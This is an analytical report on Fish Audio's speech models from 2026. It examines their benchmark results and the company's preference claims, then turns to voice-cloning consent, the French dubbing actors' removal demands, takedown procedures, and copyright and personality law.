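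No outside measurement of Fish Audio's delay on a real phone call appears to be public. *Fish Audio S2 Pro rows in a multilingual voice-cloning benchmark* describes the closest test, in which a Hugging Face user, aufklarer, ran S2 Pro locally in five languages and found it slower than two other models, OmniVoice and Chatterbox. Fish Audio replied that it would try to lower the model's real-time factor (RTF), the time taken to generate speech divided by the length of the audio. The test covered the downloadable model on one user's machine, so it is weak evidence about the speed of the newer hosted models.

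### Reading numbers, addresses and abbreviations

A fast answer is no use to a caller who hears the wrong account number. Asking the agent to repeat it takes several seconds, far more than any of these models can save on the first sound. The difficulty is that the same characters can require different words:

| Text | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| Your balance is $1250. | one thousand two hundred and fifty dollars |
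| Your code is 1250. | one two five zero |
| Your train leaves at 1250. | twelve fifty |
| The clinic is at 14 St. James St. | fourteen Saint James Street |

Developers have usually dealt with this before the text reaches the speech model, either by writing rules that turn symbols into words or by instructing the language model to spell everything out. FireRedTeam's FireRedTTS3, for example, has a separate step that converts numbers, dates, currencies and acronyms. A rule that always turns "St." into "Street" would get the clinic's address wrong, and every exception needs another rule.

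Turner reports that S3 Pro accepts text as a business's systems store it and uses the surrounding sentence to decide how to read it aloud. In the examples, "balance" and the dollar sign indicate an amount, while "code" indicates that the digits should be read separately. In the address, the first "St." comes before a name, so it is read as "Saint", and the second comes after the name, so it is read as "Street". Cao calls this "context-aware text normalization". Fish Audio hasn't explained whether the speech model does this internally or a separate model rewrites the text first.

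To pronounce a word or number correctly, the speech model may need text that the language model hasn't written yet. "Your code is 12" might continue with "50", and the word after "St." may determine whether it means "Saint" or "Street". Waiting for more text makes mistakes less likely but lengthens the silence. S3 Pro may use the same compromise as Drama 3, which looks only one piece of text ahead.

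Context doesn't help S3 Pro pronounce an unusual surname the way the customer does, or read a booking code such as "B8D3", which has to come out exactly as written. Codes, file paths and email addresses remain its weakest category, although reviewers judged 95.8% of all the difficult passages in their test correct. The model also can't detect earlier transcription errors. If the transcription step turns "fifteen" into "fifty", S3 Pro will read the wrong number back clearly, and the caller has to catch the mistake.

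## How good the voices are, by the company's tests and by others'

Testers judge synthetic speech in four main ways. They count the errors in its transcript, measure how closely the voice matches the reference audio, have another AI model score it, or play people two unlabelled recordings and ask which is better. Fish Audio has good results from all four, but the models' rankings vary widely between tests. Between April and September 2026, S2 Pro came first of seven models in the company's own blind comparison, fourth of nine in one outside test, 20th of 92 in another and first of 11 in a third.

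### Word errors

To find the word error rate (WER), a tester runs the generated speech through a speech-to-text model and compares the transcript with the original text:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the text

If the text is "The train leaves at seven from platform two" and the transcript reads "The train leaves at eleven from platform", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. For Chinese, testers usually count characters instead of words.

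The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* gives these results for Seed-TTS-Eval, a common test of cloned speech:

| Model | English | Chinese | Difficult Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S2 | 0.99% | 0.54% | 5.99% |
| Fish Audio S1 | 1.07% | 0.54% | 17.00% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 0.77% | – |
| MiniMax Speech-02 | 1.90% | 0.99% | – |
| CosyVoice 3-1.5B | 2.21% | 1.12% | 5.83% |

S2 made about one error in every 100 English words and Qwen3-TTS about one in every 80. At error rates this low, the transcriber's own mistakes start to matter. Gradium, which competes with Fish Audio, checked the remaining errors in one such test by hand and found that almost all of them came from the transcriber, typos in the test text, or two correct ways of writing the same thing. The easy sentences therefore no longer show which of the best models is better. S2's clearest improvement over S1 is on the difficult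 Chinese sentences, where CosyVoice 3 did slightly better than S2.

The choice of text also affects WER more than the choice between leading models does. S2's English WER was 0.99% on Seed-TTS-Eval, 2.43% on the more varied CV3-Eval, and 4.38% on passages of up to about three minutes. Gradium (2026) lists results from 8 September by Coval, which continuously tests hosted models in English. In those results, S2.1 Pro had a WER of 4.7%, against 4.0% for a Soniox model and 4.9% for Gradium's own. S2.1 Pro's 4.7% can't be compared directly with S2's 0.99%, because the two figures come from different texts.

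S2's results vary far more by language. Its developers used a test of 24 languages from the Chinese company MiniMax, and S2 had the lowest WER in 11 of them. These eight languages include some of its best and worst results:

| Language | Fish Audio S2 | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73% | 2.25% | 16.03% |
| Japanese | 2.76% | 3.52% | 10.65% |
| French | 3.05% | 4.10% | 5.22% |
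| Arabic | 3.50% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Greek | 5.74% | 2.02% | 0.99% |
| Vietnamese | 7.41% | 0.88% | 73.42% |
| Romanian | 10.74% | 2.88% | 1.35% |
| Hindi | 14.64% | 6.96% | 5.83% |

In Hindi, S2 got about one word in seven wrong, two and a half times the rate of ElevenLabs. In Vietnamese, it made more than eight times as many errors as MiniMax. A company serving callers in these languages would have had good reason to choose a rival in March. ElevenLabs had a 73% error rate in Vietnamese, so the version tested probably could hardly speak the language. The table doesn't name that version, and if it was an old one, the comparison may make S2 look better than it would against a newer model.

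### Likeness to the original voice

A low WER means only that the words are right. The voice could still sound like someone else's, so testers also measure speaker similarity with a voiceprint model. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

S2 had the highest similarity in 17 of MiniMax's 24 languages. In English it scored 0.797, against 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. These scores need some caution because reinforcement learning rewarded S2 for raising this type of score. A model can learn to score higher with a voiceprint network in ways that people don't hear.

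On long passages, S2 made far fewer word errors than the open model VibeVoice, which got more than a quarter of the words wrong. But S2's voice was less consistent. The developers cut each recording into three-second pieces and compared every piece with the reference audio. S2's similarity score varied more within a passage than VibeVoice's or Qwen3-TTS's, in both English and Chinese. That is a fault in an audiobook, even if every word is correct.

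Hume, which also sells synthetic voices, had people judge likeness instead. Its Voice Replication Leaderboard of 10 September 2026 covers 11 models, each of which copied 25 reference voices reading seven texts. Three people rated the results from 1 to 5. Le Fil IA reports that S2 Pro came first with 4.03, ahead of Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 (3.70) and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 (3.68). Eleven v3, a newer ElevenLabs model, came last with 2.91.

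Hume's result is stronger evidence of good cloning than the voiceprint scores, because people judged the voices and Hume had no commercial reason to favour Fish Audio. But the figures come from an automated article that nobody checked before publication, so the details are less certain than if they had come directly from Hume. In a smaller test by aufklarer, the Hugging Face user whose speed results appeared earlier, S2 Pro's clones also closely resembled the original voices in German and Arabic.

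Likeness to the original speaker and naturalness were quite separate in Hume's ratings. A test version of Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 scored best for naturalness but came eighth for likeness. A listener who has never heard the original speaker would probably prefer it to S2 Pro, but the speaker's family might not.

### Scores from an AI judge

Listening panels are slow and expensive, so some tests use an AI model to judge the speech instead. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with six kinds of difficult text: emotions, sounds such as laughter, foreign words, questions, complicated sentences, and hard-to-pronounce items such as web addresses and formulas.

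For this test, Fish Audio had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the texts to make fuller use of S2's directions. S2 read the rewritten texts aloud, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each recording with one by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts and picked the better one. S2 won 81.88% of the time, the highest rate in the table.

The figure is the share of comparisons S2 won against one OpenAI model, not the share of competitors it beat. Its closest rival, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 79.10% of its comparisons with the same OpenAI model, less than three points behind S2.

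S2 won 81.88% of the time and S1 only 36.88%, but part of S2's score also comes from the rewriting of the texts. With stronger prompts, gpt-4o-mini-tts beat the same model with ordinary prompts 62% of the time. Some rivals in the table had stronger prompts too, but Fish Audio gives no result for S2 with the original texts, so it is impossible to tell how much of its win rate would remain if a user pasted in a plain script.

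The overall score is a simple average of five categories, because the table leaves out hard-to-pronounce items for every model. That omission probably helped S2, since its successor, S2.1 Pro, misread about a fifth of codes, file paths and email addresses in a human review. S2's lowest category score was 63.39%, for foreign words, where several OpenAI models beat it.

Fish Audio made a larger claim about the Audio Turing Test, which asks whether a recording sounds like a human, a machine or something unclear. The company again used an AI judge, a model that the test's creators had built for the purpose. S2 scored 0.483 with the original texts and 0.515 after Gemini had rewritten them. The report says that the second score beats the previous best by 30%, but its own table gives 0.417 for Seed-TTS, the best model from another company:

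(0.515 − 0.417) ÷ 0.417 = 0.235, or about 24%

With the original texts, the lead is 16%. The best earlier model in the table is Fish Audio's S1, which scored 0.479. S2 beat it by about 8% with rewriting and by less than 1% without rewriting.

Even the 24% may not be a fair comparison. The table gives a spread and a range of uncertainty for each model, and for the outside models the two figures are consistent with each other. Fish Audio's models have a spread about six times as large, yet a much narrower range of uncertainty. Fish Audio must have calculated its own rows differently, and the rivals' rows may come from an earlier study with other listeners.

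The third AI-judged test, Fish Audio's own test of tags, compares S2 only with S1, so it doesn't show how S2 ranks against competitors. It does include a check of the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, against human experts. They agreed about three times in four, but some of that agreement was chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. The judge's scores for naturalness and expressiveness were only loosely correlated with the experts' scores. A lead of two or three points from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

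### The company's blind test of March and April 2026

Fish Audio's most ambitious comparison was the ten-day download experiment on its website, which also gathered preferences for developing its models. From 26 March to 5 April, each of the two versions that a user received had a 10% chance of coming secretly from a competitor, in a clone of the same voice. The version that the user downloaded won. Fish Audio's results cover 5,098 pairs:

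| Model | Strength score | Win rate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 3.07 | 65.7% | 4,573 |
| Fish Audio S1 | 1.86 | 41.0% | 3,560 |
| Eleven v3 | 1.80 | 40.6% | 766 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 1.35 | 36.2% | 359 |
| ElevenLabs Flash 2.5 | 1.00 | 29.8% | 364 |
| Inworld TTS 1.5 Max | 0.59 | 20.1% | 373 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 0.12 | 5.0% | 201 |

The strength score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which corrects for the fact that some models faced harder opponents than others. The chance that one model beats another is its score divided by the sum of the two:

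S2 Pro against Eleven v3: 3.07 ÷ (3.07 + 1.80) = 63%

S2 Pro won 60% of their 581 direct comparisons. Given that sample size, the true figure is probably between 56% and 64%, so these users clearly preferred S2 Pro. It also beat Inworld 80% to 20% and MiniMax 95% to 5%.

At least 3,035 of the 5,098 pairs, or about 60%, compared Fish Audio's S2 Pro with its own S1, although the company describes all of them as comparisons between companies. In the table, the two Fish Audio models appeared 8,133 times and the five rival models 2,063 times in total. Even if every rival appearance was against a Fish Audio model, 6,070 Fish Audio appearances would be left over, and these must be from pairs of S2 Pro against S1. At most 2,063 pairs tested a Fish Audio model against a competitor.

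Most of the wins behind S2 Pro's 65.7% win rate therefore came against its predecessor, S1. If it beat S1 as often as their scores imply, it won a little over 70% of its comparisons with rivals. The overall rate is lower than S2 Pro's rate against the other companies as a group, but higher than its rate against the strongest one.

The design has real merits. The users had written the texts themselves and wanted the recordings for their own projects, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The company also published a list of possible biases:

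- About 30% of the users had used the site before and may have grown used to the sound of its models.
- Three of the five rival models received only text without directions, so they faced different material from Eleven v3.
- MiniMax did so badly that Fish Audio suspected a fault in its own connection to the service. It stopped that part early.

The choice of voices may also have biased the test, though the company doesn't mention this. It used the 500 most popular public voices in its voice library. A voice presumably becomes popular there partly because Fish Audio's models reproduce it well, so competitors had to copy voices that users had picked for how they sounded on Fish Audio's system. A fairer test would use new recordings that no company had handled.

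The results by language come from smaller samples. S2 Pro's lead was widest in Chinese, where the scores imply it would beat Eleven v3 about 77% of the time, but there were only 329 Chinese pairs across all seven models. In languages written in Latin script, which made up more than four-fifths of the sample, Eleven v3 came second, ahead of S1.

### The claim that 66% of listeners preferred S2.1 Pro

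Publicity for the July funding round credited S2.1 Pro with winning over 66%, or "nearly 67%", of listeners. The closest published figure is the 65.7% from the spring test, which rounds to 66%. But that figure is for S2 Pro. The test ended in early April, before S2.1 Pro came out in June.

Fish Audio may have carried the older model's result over to the new one, or it may have run a second test without publishing it. A second test is slightly more likely, since nobody would normally round 65.7% to "nearly 67%". No public description of such a test is known, so its sample size, list of rivals and method can't be judged. If the number comes from the spring test, it is the wrong one for a claim about competitors, because most of that test's comparisons were with S1.

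### Blind tests run by others

VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026) reports a larger test from June. People compared nine models in six languages without knowing which was which. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash won 86.9% of the comparisons that had a winner, and Eleven v3 won 71.1%. S2 Pro came fourth with 42.4%, barely ahead of the models from Cartesia, OpenAI and MiniMax.

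VoiceArena also asked people to mark specific faults. They reported added words in 2.22% of S2 Pro's recordings, the lowest rate of the nine models, against 2.69% for Gemini and 10.45% for xAI's Grok. Recordings with added words won only 8.3% of the time. S2 Pro's rate is uncertain because it appeared 1,802 times, while most rivals appeared more than 12,000 times. The mix of languages could also have helped it. Grok's rate was 1.4% in English and 18% in Arabic, so a model that read more English than the others would look more reliable than it is.

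Vapi, whose platform lets businesses build voice agents with models from many suppliers, runs the Humanness Index. Listeners hear two models read the same customer-service text in the same cloned voice, at telephone quality, and choose the one that sounds more human. Scores are scaled so that a recording of a real person gets 100.

On 31 July, Vapi's page on Fish Audio ranked S2.1 Pro first with a score of 101, apparently higher than a human voice's. The model had received only 103 votes, and Vapi gave its likely rank as anywhere from first to ninth. A few days later, after 23 more votes brought the total to 126, its score was down to 94, and Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 99.

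Fish Audio had also generated its 80 test recordings itself and sent them to Vapi, which checked them against the script. Vapi accepts recordings from companies when it can't reach a model through its own system. Fish Audio could therefore have generated each line several times and sent the best take, though there is no evidence that it did. Vapi has an interest too, since a leaderboard that changes every few weeks gives customers a good reason to use a platform that lets them swap models.

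Artificial Analysis runs the most closely documented of these tests, the Speech Arena. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most votes come from a paid panel. Panelists for the English tests are native speakers living in the United States or Britain. They must play a minimum part of both recordings and then pick one, with no option for a tie. The firm says no provider pays it for a listing or a good result.

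It converts the votes into Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* from about early August, Simba 3.2 led with 1,229 points. S2.1 Pro was 14th with 1,139, and S2 Pro was 20th with 1,123. The 90-point gap means that listeners would choose Simba 3.2 over S2.1 Pro only about 63% of the time. For someone who wants to run a model at home, the ranking of the 15 models with open weights is more useful than the overall one. S2 Pro ranked first among them, as it had in Artificial Analysis' June ranking.

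S2.1 Pro was only slightly better than S2 Pro, at least by this measure. Its 16-point lead gives it a 52% chance of beating S2 Pro, and the margin of error on each score is 14 points.

CX Foundation's *Fish Audio* (2026), published on 8 September, says that Fish Audio asked the research firm for an independent evaluation of its models. CX Foundation worked with Opus Research to compare the S2 models with those of ten competitors on response time, voice quality, languages, integration and cost. It concluded that no single model is best for every purpose.

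The study adds little to the evidence on how the voices sound. It looks more like a buyer's guide than a listening test, and its public summary contains no scores. The summary also doesn't say whether Fish Audio paid for the work. A company can influence the questions in a study it requests, even if the researchers answer them honestly.

### Why the rankings differ

S2 Pro and Eleven v3 took part in four of these tests, and each model won two:

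| Test | What people compared | S2 Pro | Eleven v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio, spring | Clones of popular library voices | 60% of direct meetings | 40% |
| VoiceArena, June | The same sentences in six languages | 42.4% of decided comparisons | 71.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, August | Each company's own voices, in English | 1,123 points | 1,173 points |
| Hume, September | Likeness to 25 reference voices | 4.03 out of 5 | 2.91 out of 5 |

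The results most likely differ because the voices came from different sources. S2 Pro won both tests in which the models had to copy a particular person. Eleven v3 was ahead in the Speech Arena, where each company supplies up to eight of its own ready-made voices. Listeners can vote for a pleasant stock voice for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hume's test is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to clone their own voice, while the Speech Arena is useful to someone who needs a ready-made one, such as a dentist who wants a friendly voice for a receptionist.

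The length of the reference audio also affects the comparison. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes for its instant cloning, according to Le Fil IA. A test that gives every model the same ten seconds uses equal inputs but favors models built for short samples.

The listeners in these tests also want different things. Fish Audio's website users mostly wanted a recording to keep, and many of them used tags to direct the performance. Artificial Analysis includes customer-service texts and strings of digits, and its listeners aren't judging voices for projects of their own. VoiceArena covers Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese, three of the languages in which S2 had a higher word error rate than its best rival.

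Some differences are too large for these factors to explain. In Fish Audio's test, S2 Pro beat MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD 95% of the time. In the Speech Arena, the same MiniMax model scored 49 points higher than S2 Pro, which means listeners there would prefer MiniMax about 57% of the time. The two were almost level in VoiceArena. Fish Audio was probably right to suspect a problem with its own connection to MiniMax, and that row of its results is best ignored.

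In April, Fish Audio complained that Artificial Analysis used short, simple sentences in its tests, and wrote that public leaderboards had become marketing tools. It accused unnamed companies of tuning their models to the test sentences and organising votes. In December, it opened its announcement of S3 Pro by citing two first-place rankings from Artificial Analysis.

### Reading difficult text

One of those first places came from the Pronunciation Robustness test, which is closer to an exam than a vote. Every model reads the same English sentences in a single American voice, and each sentence contains at least one difficult item, such as "Chapter XVII" or an email address. Reviewers hear the clips in random order without the models' names. They decide whether each item was right, and at least three people judge nearly every clip. The score is:

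correct judgements ÷ (correct judgements + incorrect judgements)

Artificial Analysis leaves out answers of "I could not tell" and excludes any reviewer who fails a hidden check on attention. Cao reports these scores:

| Model | Score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 74.4% | 25.6% |

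S3 Pro made half as many errors as ElevenLabs v4 and about a third as many as S2.1 Pro. This result is the best outside evidence for any current Fish Audio model, because people checked each item against a list of accepted readings, so their taste in voices hardly mattered. Cao claims first place overall and for shorthand such as numbers and dates, which suggests that other models led in at least some of the other three categories.

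The test covers only English, so it doesn't show how well S3 Pro reads a Hindi address. Artificial Analysis also publishes example clips, and Fish Audio built S3 Pro for very similar kinds of text. A business could test the model on a few hundred names and order numbers from its own records.

S3 Pro also scored 100% in a test by Cekura, which makes software for testing voice agents. Speech-to-text systems transcribed the recordings, and an item counted only if the transcript was correct. The score independently supports the pronunciation result, as Turner says, but four models reached 100%. S2.1 Pro and Drama 3 each scored 97.3%, although S2.1 Pro had made far more errors when people listened. Cekura's test is evidently too easy to rank the best models.

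### The standings in early December 2026

Cao says S3 Pro is tied for first place in the Speech Arena. Artificial Analysis orders models by exact score but also gives each a range of possible ranks, so the tie may refer to those ranges rather than to identical scores. Shortly before S3 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* listed Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus first, with 1,349 points.

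If S3 Pro is near that score and the scale hasn't changed since August, it is about 200 points above S2.1 Pro's score at that time. Listeners would then choose it over the older model roughly three times out of four. That would be a much larger improvement than the one from S2 Pro to S2.1 Pro.

Models rarely hold first place in the arena for long. Fun-Realtime-TTS led in June and Simba 3.2 in early August. By mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Eleven v4 first with 1,341 points, and Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus overtook it within about two weeks. S2.1 Pro's 14th place and S3 Pro's tie for first came only four months apart, so buyers who rely on the ranking should check it on the day they decide.

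Artificial Analysis also runs a Controlled Voice Arena, in which all the models copy the same professional recordings. It would be the best place to check whether Fish Audio's advantage in cloning holds up with a large panel. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported that another Alibaba model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, recently took first place there with 1,177 points. That score can't be compared with the 1,349 in the main arena, because each arena has its own fixed point of 1,000.

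## Whose voices are cloned: consent, removal and the law

Getting a speaker's consent matters more as models copy voices more closely. Fish Audio lets users add voices to its public library and deals with objections afterwards. In January 2026 this led to a dispute with French dubbing actors, who had found clones of their voices on the site.

### How a voice enters the library

To clone a voice, a user uploads reference audio, waits a few seconds and publishes the result under a name. Fish Audio's terms of use, which took effect in August 2024, make the user promise that the upload violates nobody's rights and take sole responsibility for it. The terms allow the company to scan uploads for infringement but don't require it to. In answers on Product Hunt's *Fish Audio S1* page, the company compared its system to YouTube's, saying that users must have the rights to the voices they clone and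 that accounts that break this rule get strikes.

Users therefore must declare that they have the rights, but they don't have to prove it. The exception is a type of clone that Fish Audio introduced in June. According to the company's *Professional Voice Cloning* (2026), the owner of the voice must read a randomly chosen passage aloud, live, before training starts. Software then compares the voiceprint of that reading with the uploaded recordings.

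| | Instant clone | Professional clone | Designed voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | From 10 seconds of audio | 10 to 180 minutes of clean audio | A written description |
| Proof of ownership | None listed | Live reading by the voice's owner | Not needed |
| Time to create | About a minute | 1 to 2 hours | About 15 seconds |

In the same post, Fish Audio criticised cloning tools that only ask users to tick a box saying they have the right to the audio. Its own instant clones also depend on the user's word, and a stranger can make one from a clip found online.

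By July the company was advertising instant clones from five seconds of audio. At a normal speaking pace that is about 12 words, the length of a short voicemail greeting. If every clone needed ten minutes of clean speech, actors and podcasters would still be exposed, but most private people would be hard to copy because few have that much of their own voice online.

People who choose a voice from the library have no reliable way to check whether its owner agreed. The terms give them permission to use public uploads, but an uploader can't pass on rights they never had. One entry is titled *Copyrighted Voice (Don't use this)*. In its sample, the voice of a middle-aged male narrator warns that people who use it could lose their online business or channel. The uploader and the voice's owner are unknown, and the entry may be a joke, but the site offered it to the public.

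On 22 February, about three weeks after the French actors' first letters, Fish Audio's *Is There an AI That Can Clone Famous Voices?* (2026) said that every voice in the library was either synthetic or came from a consenting user. The company could not have known this, because it adds voices to the library without checking them. The article also promised "Zero Cease-and-Desist Letters" in a heading. This presumably referred to letters sent to customers, since Fish Audio had recently received some itself.

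In an April guide for voice actors, Fish Audio (2026) made the narrower claim that every voice in its "official library" was a voluntary contribution. The guide didn't define "official library", which may cover only a small part of the public collection.

### Whether contributors get paid

The Next Web reported in July that people who submit their voices get paid when someone uses them. A month earlier, Fish Audio had said it was still building revenue sharing, starting with professional clones. The company's 2024 terms give it a royalty-free licence to whatever users upload.

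The company's post is the more precise source, so ordinary contributors probably couldn't count on being paid in the summer of 2026. Some professionals may have individual contracts, because Fish Audio invites voice actors to write in about licensing their voices. Neither source gives a rate.

If Fish Audio paid for unverified voices, someone could upload an actor's voice and collect the money if it became popular. The company therefore has good reason to verify owners before it shares revenue with them.

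Actors can't currently delete a professional clone once it is finished. This is the only kind of clone that its owner can't withdraw, and also the kind that gets Fish Audio's strictest consent check. The company says its planned payment system needs stable records, and it promises more options later.

### The French actors' notices

On 30 January 2026, eight French dubbing actors sent formal notices to Fish Audio and another American platform, VoiceDub. Together they dub stars such as Harrison Ford, Julia Roberts and Angelina Jolie into French. They had asked a court officer to record that clones of their voices were online, according to Particle.news' *Eight French Dubbing Actors Serve U.S. AI Firms Over Alleged Voice Cloning*, a summary of news reports. That record would preserve the evidence if a platform deleted the clones.

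The actors gave the companies eight days to remove every clone of their voices, demanded €20,000 each in damages and said they would sue if the companies refused. President Emmanuel Macron and the footballer Kylian Mbappé were reportedly among the other voices on offer.

VoiceDub was the first to remove models. In February the actors' lawyer, Jonathan Elkaim, said it had taken down about a dozen. Particle.news' *VoiceDub Pulls Alleged French Voice Clones After Legal Threats* reported that the contested voices were still available on Fish Audio at that point.

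The same month, about 4,000 actors and filmmakers signed an open letter against what they called the "organised plundering" of their work by AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a passage about hundreds of lesser-known artists who sign away their voices because they can't afford to turn down a contract. A better check on uploads wouldn't help these artists, because on paper they have consented.

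Seventeen more actors joined the original eight, and by 2 April the group had got 47 models removed. The OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models*, an automated entry in its AI incident database, counts 47 across Fish Audio and VoiceDub. Del Amo (2026), in *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* on a Madrid dubbing school's blog, attributes all 47 to Fish Audio. If the OECD's count is right and about a dozen of the models were on VoiceDub, roughly 35 were on Fish Audio.

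There was an average of nearly two models per actor, so some actors must have had more than one clone removed. Fish Audio took about two months to remove the clones, though the actors had asked it to do so within eight days.

Neither company had agreed to pay damages by 4 November, when del Amo's article appeared, and no court ruling on the claims is publicly known. The removals followed letters rather than a judgment, so they don't bind any other platform, though some headlines called them a victory. Elkaim still hopes for a precedent. If the companies refuse to follow French and European law, he wants a court to bar them from operating in France.

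Damages for 25 actors would total €500,000, or roughly 1% of what Fish Audio raised in July. The company could afford that, but if the case set a precedent, similar claims over 1,000 voices would cost €20 million.

### What Spanish voice actors planned

The French result encouraged actors in Spain. In November, Pasave, an alliance of most Spanish dubbing and voice-over unions, was considering legal action against platforms that offer clones of its members' voices. Del Amo's sources reported dozens of cases, mainly involving actors who dub the most famous American stars and characters.

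Claudio Serrano, the Spanish voice of Batman, complained that a platform had listed his name and picture with a sample of his cloned voice. Del Amo doesn't name that platform or say which companies Pasave might sue, so Fish Audio may not be one of them.

The sources said that platforms usually delete a clone when someone objects, but that it soon reappears. This is the Spanish actors' main complaint. Pasave had already pushed studios in 2025 to put clauses against AI use into their contracts. Those clauses bind the studios but can't prevent a stranger from copying ten seconds of dialogue from a film.

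### Fish Audio's removal process

Fish Audio published its guide for voice actors on 15 April, two weeks after the French removals. The guide treats a complaint about a voice as a request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This American law protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they remove the material promptly after a valid notice.

The claimant has to open a Fish Audio account, identify the clone and supply a government-issued photo ID, plus a signed letter of authorisation if an agent files the claim. They must also supply evidence that links the person to the voice, such as film credits, press coverage or a contract. The company won't act on a message that only says "this sounds like me".

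These requirements make it harder to file false claims, such as one meant to get a competitor's popular voice taken down. But professionals can meet them much more easily than private people can. For example, a teacher whose voice was cloned by pupils as a prank has no film credits to show.

In July the company added a faster route, the Voice Ownership Dispute, which claimants open from the clone's page. It includes voice verification, in which claimants presumably read a sentence aloud, as the owners of professional clones do, and software compares the recording with the disputed voice. That would help the teacher, who could use her own voice as evidence, but a dead actor's heirs would still need the manual route.

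Fish Audio says removals now take less than three minutes, The Next Web reported. The company has not explained the point from which it measures this time. Three minutes is plausible for an automatic comparison after the claimant has completed every step, but less plausible for a case that requires staff to examine a contract. Even if the figure applies only to simple cases, it is a great improvement on the two months the French actors waited.

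### What removal can't undo

Quick removal helps only people who know about the clone. The owner of a voice can search the library by name, but an uploader can give a clone a name like "Deep narrator 4". Listening to five seconds of each of two million voices would take almost 2,800 hours.

Users can also keep a clone private, and someone who plans to deceive the speaker's family with it has no reason to publish it. The dispute process starts from a clone's page, so it is of little use against clones that nobody else can see.

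Deleting a clone doesn't delete the speech people have already made with it. At the speed Fish Audio measured for S2, a server could generate another 15 minutes of speech during a three-minute removal. Fish Audio acknowledges in its terms of use that material may survive wherever other users have copied or stored it.

People can also recreate the clone by using the saved speech as reference audio. Anyone who has downloaded S2's weights can do this on their own computer, where Fish Audio can't see or stop it. Releasing updated weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the weights don't contain the actor's clone.

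Other software makes home cloning easier still. *Cloner une voix depuis son PC n’a jamais été aussi simple !* (Duc, 2026) describes VoiceStudio, an open-source application that clones voices and dubs videos on the user's own computer. Software like this has no online catalogue from which an actor could have a voice removed.

Removing a voice from the library still helps. It takes away a ready-made clone that anyone could find and try within seconds, and it should stop other companies from using that clone through the API. Most people who want a pleasant narrator will pick another voice, but removal is much less effective against someone who wants a particular person's voice.

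### Why copyright notices fit a voice poorly

Copyright protects a particular recording, not the speaker's voice. If a user uploads ten seconds of dialogue from a dubbed film as reference audio, the owner of the soundtrack can demand the clip's removal because it copies the soundtrack. But when the clone says "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow", the new audio contains no part of that recording.

The actor may not be able to use copyright even against the clip, because the film company usually owns the recording. Fish Audio's terms require a copyright notice to come from the owner or someone acting for the owner, and to include a statement made under penalty of perjury. Film credits prove that the actor spoke the lines, but they don't prove ownership of the recording.

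In its April guide, Fish Audio asks mainly for proof of identity, so in practice it seems to be deciding whose voice it is, not who owns a recording. That is the more useful question for an actor, but it makes "DMCA" a poor description of the process, and an actor can't be sure what the company would do if the uploader disputed the claim on copyright grounds.

In July 2025, a federal court in New York ruled on a copyright claim by two voice-over actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who had accused the text-to-speech company Lovo of selling clones of their voices under invented names. As Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* explains, the case confirmed that copyright doesn't protect the attributes of a voice. The actors' experts had described the clones as replicas, but this didn't affect the copyright question.

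The court also dismissed the trademark claims over the clones, but it let the actors continue with a claim under the right of publicity, which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity (de Leon, 2025, *Federal Court Dismisses Trademark and Copyright Claims Over AI Voice Clones*). Laws about identity are therefore more promising than laws about recordings for people whose voices have been cloned.

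### Voice rights in Europe

French law has both kinds of protection. Performers have a right in their recorded performances, but Mouron (2026) argues in *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle* that this right doesn't extend to the voice itself. Like copyright, it doesn't cover a clone that speaks new lines, because the clone doesn't repeat a performance.

The French actors rely first on Article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects privacy and personality. Their lawyers argue that an actor's voice is part of the person and not just a sound. But Mouron points out that the public has to be able to connect the voice with its owner, and that this connection is less obvious than with a face. Many people in France would recognise Julia Roberts's French voice without knowing the actor's name.

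Mouron gives the example of Françoise Cadol, the French voice of the video game heroine Lara Croft since 1996. A compilation of older *Tomb Raider* games released in 2025 included new lines in a clone of Cadol's voice, made without asking her. The publisher removed the lines after a formal notice, so no court had to decide whether players were hearing Cadol's voice or the character's.

Del Amo lists several other arguments that the lawyers have used against Fish Audio and VoiceDub:

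- A voice is biometric data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, so the companies needed explicit consent to process it.
- The platforms compete unfairly by profiting from reputations that the actors built.
- Actors license their performances for a particular film, not for training AI, and can withdraw their consent if someone distorts their work.
- French law applies to American companies that offer their services to people in France.

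Under the GDPR, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to process it. The GDPR's special rules for biometric data apply when a system uses the data to identify someone. They may not cover Fish Audio's voice cloning, which imitates people rather than identifying them, but they more clearly cover its voiceprint checks.

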